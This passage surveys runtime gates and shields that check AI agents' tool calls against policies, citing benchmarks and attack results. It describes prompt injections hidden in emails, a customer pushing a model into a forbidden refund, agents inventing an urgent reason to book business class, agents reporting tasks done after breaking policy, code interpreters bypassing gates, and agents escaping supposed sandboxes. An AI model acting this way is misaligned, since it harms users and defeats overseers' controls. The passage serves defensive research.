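*AgentSpec* (2025) presents an earlier and simpler rule language. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a payment and the amount exceeds a limit, the system asks the user to confirm. The same format covers agents that run code, control robots or drive cars. However, Kamath and colleagues point out that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the data the tools store, such as who owns an order.

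They compared the systems on 115 ordinary retail tasks, with the open model Qwen3-32B as the agent. The second column counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy.

| Gate | Followed the policy | Completed the task within the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

The 100 per cent is expected from the proof, since Agent-C blocks every call that breaks the rules as written. The gain in completed tasks is more informative, but part of it arises because tasks finished by breaking a rule don't count as completed. With the same model, agents using AgentSpec completed 38.7 per cent of the airline tasks, against 35.8 per cent with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones.

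Stronger models need the gate less in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail policy in 93 per cent of ordinary tasks without a gate. But in 17 other cases, where the customer tried to make it break the rules, the model followed the policy in only 23.5 per cent and did what the customer wanted in 29.4 per cent. In one case, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and the model tried to issue the refund though its instructions forbade it. Agent-C compared the account with the stored payment method and blocked the call. With the gate, the model broke no rules in the 17 cases.

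The checks take time. An average ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without a gate.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, protects agents that read untrusted text. One language model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages and extracts the values that the program needs. An instruction hidden in an email therefore cannot add a step to the plan, but it can still corrupt a value, such as the address to which the program sends a file. To limit this, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before each tool call. CaMeL cannot easily handle requests such as "do what this email asks", where the steps depend on the untrusted text.

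### What a gate can enforce

Ray asks which policies any gate of this kind could enforce, given that many tool calls are irreversible. He requires a gate to be *sound*, meaning that no sequence of proposed calls leads to a violation, and *transparent*, meaning that it never changes a run that complies with the policy.

His theorem states that such a gate exists exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise the policy's good prefixes from the information available to it. One half of the proof describes the gate, which tracks the history and blocks any call that would turn a good prefix into a bad one. For the other half, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some run violates it even though every prefix of that run is good. A transparent gate has to allow each step, because the run could still comply, so it allows the whole violation.

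One such policy is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. Ligatti and colleagues' edit automata could enforce it by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrived. A gate has to allow or block the payment immediately. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks it, it has interfered with a run that might have complied. Letting the gate rewrite calls doesn't enable it to enforce any additional policies.

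The theorem assumes that blocking a call has no effect on the outside world. This establishes half of closure, because every state then has a safe action: doing nothing. The assumption is reasonable for an assistant that sends emails, but not for one that steers a car.

### A transfer cap and personal data

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules:

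- It may not transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day.
- Once the user has revoked its access, it may not send anything.
- It may not email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.

The gate can check the first rule exactly if it keeps a running total for each recipient and day, as with the purchasing agent's spending limit, and has a clock that the agent cannot change. It needs only one bit of memory to check the second rule.

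Designers can also check rules of this kind for mistakes. For some rule languages, no algorithm can determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything. A language has this problem if it includes two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Ray shows that the question is decidable for a more limited language, in which totals only grow and the gate compares them with fixed limits. That language can still express caps and revoked access.

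The third rule is harder to check than whether a recipient is on a list, because no simple test determines whether an email contains personal data. A first name may identify nobody in one email and a particular patient in another. The gate therefore relies on a judge, usually a language model, to score each email, and blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless emails. Ray's theorem still applies if one treats the judge's answer as the truth, but then the gate enforces "never send what the judge classifies as personal data" instead of the rule the user wanted.

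To see how good such judges are, Ray had 23 models score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text hidden in emails and web pages tries to hijack an agent. The instructions were 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Given one of each, the best judge scored the attacker's goal as more dangerous 86 per cent of the time and the worst did so 66 per cent of the time. (A coin would manage 50.)

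Turning such scores into a guarantee meant blocking many ordinary tasks. Ray set each judge's threshold with conformal prediction, the method that Scarbro and colleagues used for the taxiing aircraft. With a target of missing at most 10 per cent of the attackers' goals, one of the better judges missed only 1 per cent but blocked 78 per cent of the ordinary tasks. With a target of 5 per cent, every judge blocked everything. That was probably due more to the small sample than to the judges. Ray used half the examples to set each threshold, which left 17 or 18 attackers' goals, and the standard method needs at least 19 to certify a limit of 5 per cent.

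Long tasks also need a much stricter target. Under the simplest version of Ray's guarantee, keeping the risk of an unsafe run below 5 per cent over 20 calls means the judge can miss only 0.25 per cent of violations at each call.

### What judged gates cost in use

Ray tested what happens when an agent keeps working after a gate blocks one of its calls, which scores on a fixed list of instructions do not measure. Ray ran a small language-model agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate, and then again with each of two judges checking its calls.

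| | No gate | Strict gate | Light gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Share of calls blocked | – | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The strict gate prevented most of the attacks, but it blocked 78 per cent of all calls, and blocking that many at random would also have stopped many attacks. The light gate hardly affected the agent's work, but it reduced attacks by less, and that reduction could be due to chance. The agent completed only a quarter of its tasks even without a gate, so the gates may affect a stronger agent's work differently.

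A gate can cause attacks to succeed that would otherwise fail. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Blocking a call changes what the agent does next, and the next call may be worse. Ray proves that tests without a gate cannot, in general, reveal how an agent will respond to a blocked call, because two agents can behave identically until a gate blocks one of their calls, after which one gives up and the other tries a different violation.

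### Simple gates that raise success

Gates do not always make an agent less useful. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline's customer-service agent in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The booking software lets the agent cancel any existing reservation, even when the airline's policy forbids it. When the agent breaks the policy, it therefore sees no error and may report that it has completed the task. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, an inexpensive model, and in 78 per cent of its failures the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

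Reddy and colleagues added four short checks written in ordinary code. One blocks cancellations that the fare, timing or insurance rules forbid. The others check baggage charges, prevent changes to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before changing it. When a check blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

The share of successful runs rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with three times as many runs and found almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. In the original experiment, 25 of the 31 additional successful runs came from tasks in which a check blocked something. The small improvement in the other tasks could be due to chance. With a stronger model, gpt-5.2, the share rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

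The cancellation check produced almost all of the gain. It blocked 161 calls, all of which broke the policy. For another of the four checks, only 5 per cent of the blocked calls did. Even a check written in exact code can block mostly permitted calls if its author has misunderstood the policy or written the check too broadly.

The results differ from Ray's mainly because the cancellation check uses facts from a database, while his gates had to determine what a request meant. A forbidden cancellation also makes the task fail, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to succeed. The experiments differ in other ways; for example, nobody was attacking the airline's agent. In a retail domain, where the tools already block forbidden changes, the gates added little.

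### Rules that need a fuller record

A rule about the past helps only if the gate has a record of the relevant events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this on runs that other researchers had already recorded. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action:

- destroying data
- switching off protections
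- moving money
- sending data out
- operating or reconfiguring devices

An existing monitoring program then checked the recorded calls against the rules.

At least one rule fired in 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks on AgentDojo's GPT-4o agents. The rules also flagged 71.8 per cent of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection in which several harmless-looking calls lead to a harmful one. But they also fired in 29.3 per cent of AgentDojo's ordinary runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4 per cent of the successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of the legitimate runs, the latter because customers' real requests also involved moving money.

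The rules were imprecise because the AgentDojo records contain no approvals, so "moving money requires approval" became "never move money". Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. Rules that also checked where the payee's details came from were better at separating attacks from ordinary work, but an attacker may be able to write to the record these rules rely on. A single planted line defeated a simple version of the check in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each value to the lookup that produced it blocked this attack without reducing detection.

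Kekatos and colleagues never ran an agent, so the firing rate of 29.3 per cent does not show what share of the ordinary tasks a gate would have spoiled. They consider these general rules suitable for selecting runs for people to review, but not for blocking calls automatically.

### From a company manual to a shield

An agent can obey every prohibition and still fail, for example by trying the same blocked call again and again. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, describe a shield that also suggests what to do next. It starts from the kind of manual that a company writes for its staff. In their example, the manual for booking business trips has these rules:

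1. Check the distance before any booking.
2. Do not book flights for distances under 500 km.
3. Book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

One language model translates the manual into formal rules, and another invents sequences of calls and labels each as allowed or forbidden. Ordinary software looks for disagreements between the rules and the labels, and the models revise one or the other until the rules and labels agree or the models reach a limit on attempts. Agreement is evidence that the translation is right, but not proof.

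The software then turns the rules about the order of calls into a game like the one used to build Alshiekh and colleagues' shields. Solving the game identifies which calls break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and which bring the task closer to completion. A separate check covers the values in each call, such as the ticket class.

Suppose the agent has to book a trip from Toronto to Chicago and tries to reserve a train straight away. MENTOR blocks the call and returns the rule about distances, with a suggestion to check the distance between the two cities. The distance is 700 km, so the agent may then book a flight, but not in business class, because nobody has said that the trip is urgent. Anand and colleagues found that agents without a shield often invented an urgent reason.

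MENTOR also does not let the agent declare the task finished until a booking has succeeded. Alpern and Schneider's distinction implies that removing actions cannot make an agent book anything, so the shield gives reminders instead. After a set number of calls, the shield lets the agent stop even if the task is incomplete.

The table shows results for two commercial models in three of the four domains of MANTRA, a benchmark by the same four researchers. Each figure is the estimated percentage of tasks that the agent would complete correctly five times out of five.

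| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 points, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Small open models gained much more on another benchmark, AgentOrca. In its healthcare domain, Llama 3.1 rose from 0 to 85 per cent and Gemma 4 from 15 to 82.

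The shield still relies on a language model's judgment at one step, where the model turns the user's request and any tool results written in prose into facts such as "the distance is at least 500 km". If the model gets a fact wrong, the shield correctly applies the rules to the wrong situation. Extracting facts is easier than deciding whether a call is acceptable, and Anand and colleagues found that even small commercial models did it well. Translating the manual was harder, and compliance dropped when they used weaker models for it.

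### Learning the unsafe set from outcomes

Many tasks have no manual, and for some of them, such as steering a car, blocking a call is unsafe. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, describes ReGuard, a guardrail for such tasks. ReGuard learns from simulated outcomes which situations can still end well, and what to do when the agent proposes an action that would take it outside them.

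ReGuard uses the same value function as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but estimates the value from a written description of the situation. Pandya and colleagues trained it by fine-tuning a small language model with reinforcement learning in a simulator.

One of their tests involves a shopping cart with seven items:

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in dollars | 14.47 | 16.99 | 23.95 | 34.00 | 68.50 | 101.99 | 209.99 |

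The agent can remove five items before checkout, and the total must then be at most 50 dollars. An ordinary language-model agent removed E, C and A first. This left the cart in a doomed state, meaning the agent could no longer succeed, because it had two removals left and even the two cheapest remaining items, B and D, cost 50.99 dollars together. The agent finished with a total of 118.98 dollars. ReGuard kept B and C, which cost 40.94 dollars.

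ReGuard stayed within the budget on seven of eight carts, and the ordinary agent did so on five. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also stayed within it on seven without special training, so this test doesn't show that learned guardrails are necessary.

The difference was clearer in the driving test. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs, compared with 39.5 per cent for GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, which Pandya and colleagues had simply asked to act as a safety filter. They also trained a monitor to recognise only actions that cause a crash at the next step. Combining this monitor with a good recovery policy barely helped, because by the time it flagged an action, the car often could not avoid the obstacle.

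ReGuard still failed in 18.8 per cent of its driving runs. It overestimated its ability to recover, and recognised only 56 per cent of the actions after which its recovery policy failed. As with other learned value functions, nobody has proved that its estimates are right. It also needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, which developers don't have for most office work, and it must be trained for one fixed definition of failure.

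### Actions that are not on the list

Gates on tool calls depend on the agent being able to affect the world only through the listed tools. In Kamath and colleagues' mathematical model, the set of tools is fixed. But many agents have a general tool, such as a *code interpreter*, which runs any program that the language model writes. Adding this one tool to the list lets the agent do anything that a program on that computer can do. If Sofia Li's agent had a code interpreter with access to the shop's database, it could read her order with a few lines of code instead of calling the order lookup, so the rule about identifying the customer would never apply.

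The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues implies that a gate that reads each program before it runs can stop every harmful program only by blocking some harmless ones too. The gate could instead check each file the program opens and each connection it makes. The actions then form a fixed list again, but they are harder to interpret. The operating system can detect that a program is reading part of a database file, but not that it is looking up a customer's order. The designers therefore have to express the shop's policy in terms of files and connections.

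A program that an agent writes can also keep acting after the agent has finished. Saving a file changes very little, but if the computer runs that file every night, a gate on the agent's tool calls won't check what the program does. The safe set therefore has to account for what the agent leaves behind.

Anand and colleagues note that their shield doesn't check what an agent tells people, which can also be harmful. An agent may follow the rules when it looks up an address and then give the address to the wrong person.

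Developers often run code-writing agents in a *sandbox*, an environment cut off from other systems. Any guarantee then depends on the sandbox being as closed as its designers believe. In 2026, agents under test reached outside systems from environments their developers had thought were isolated, as Anadolu Agency reported in July. The agents in the retail and airline benchmarks have only a fixed set of customer-service tools, so Agent-C's perfect record there is little evidence of how it would perform with agents that can write and run their own programs.
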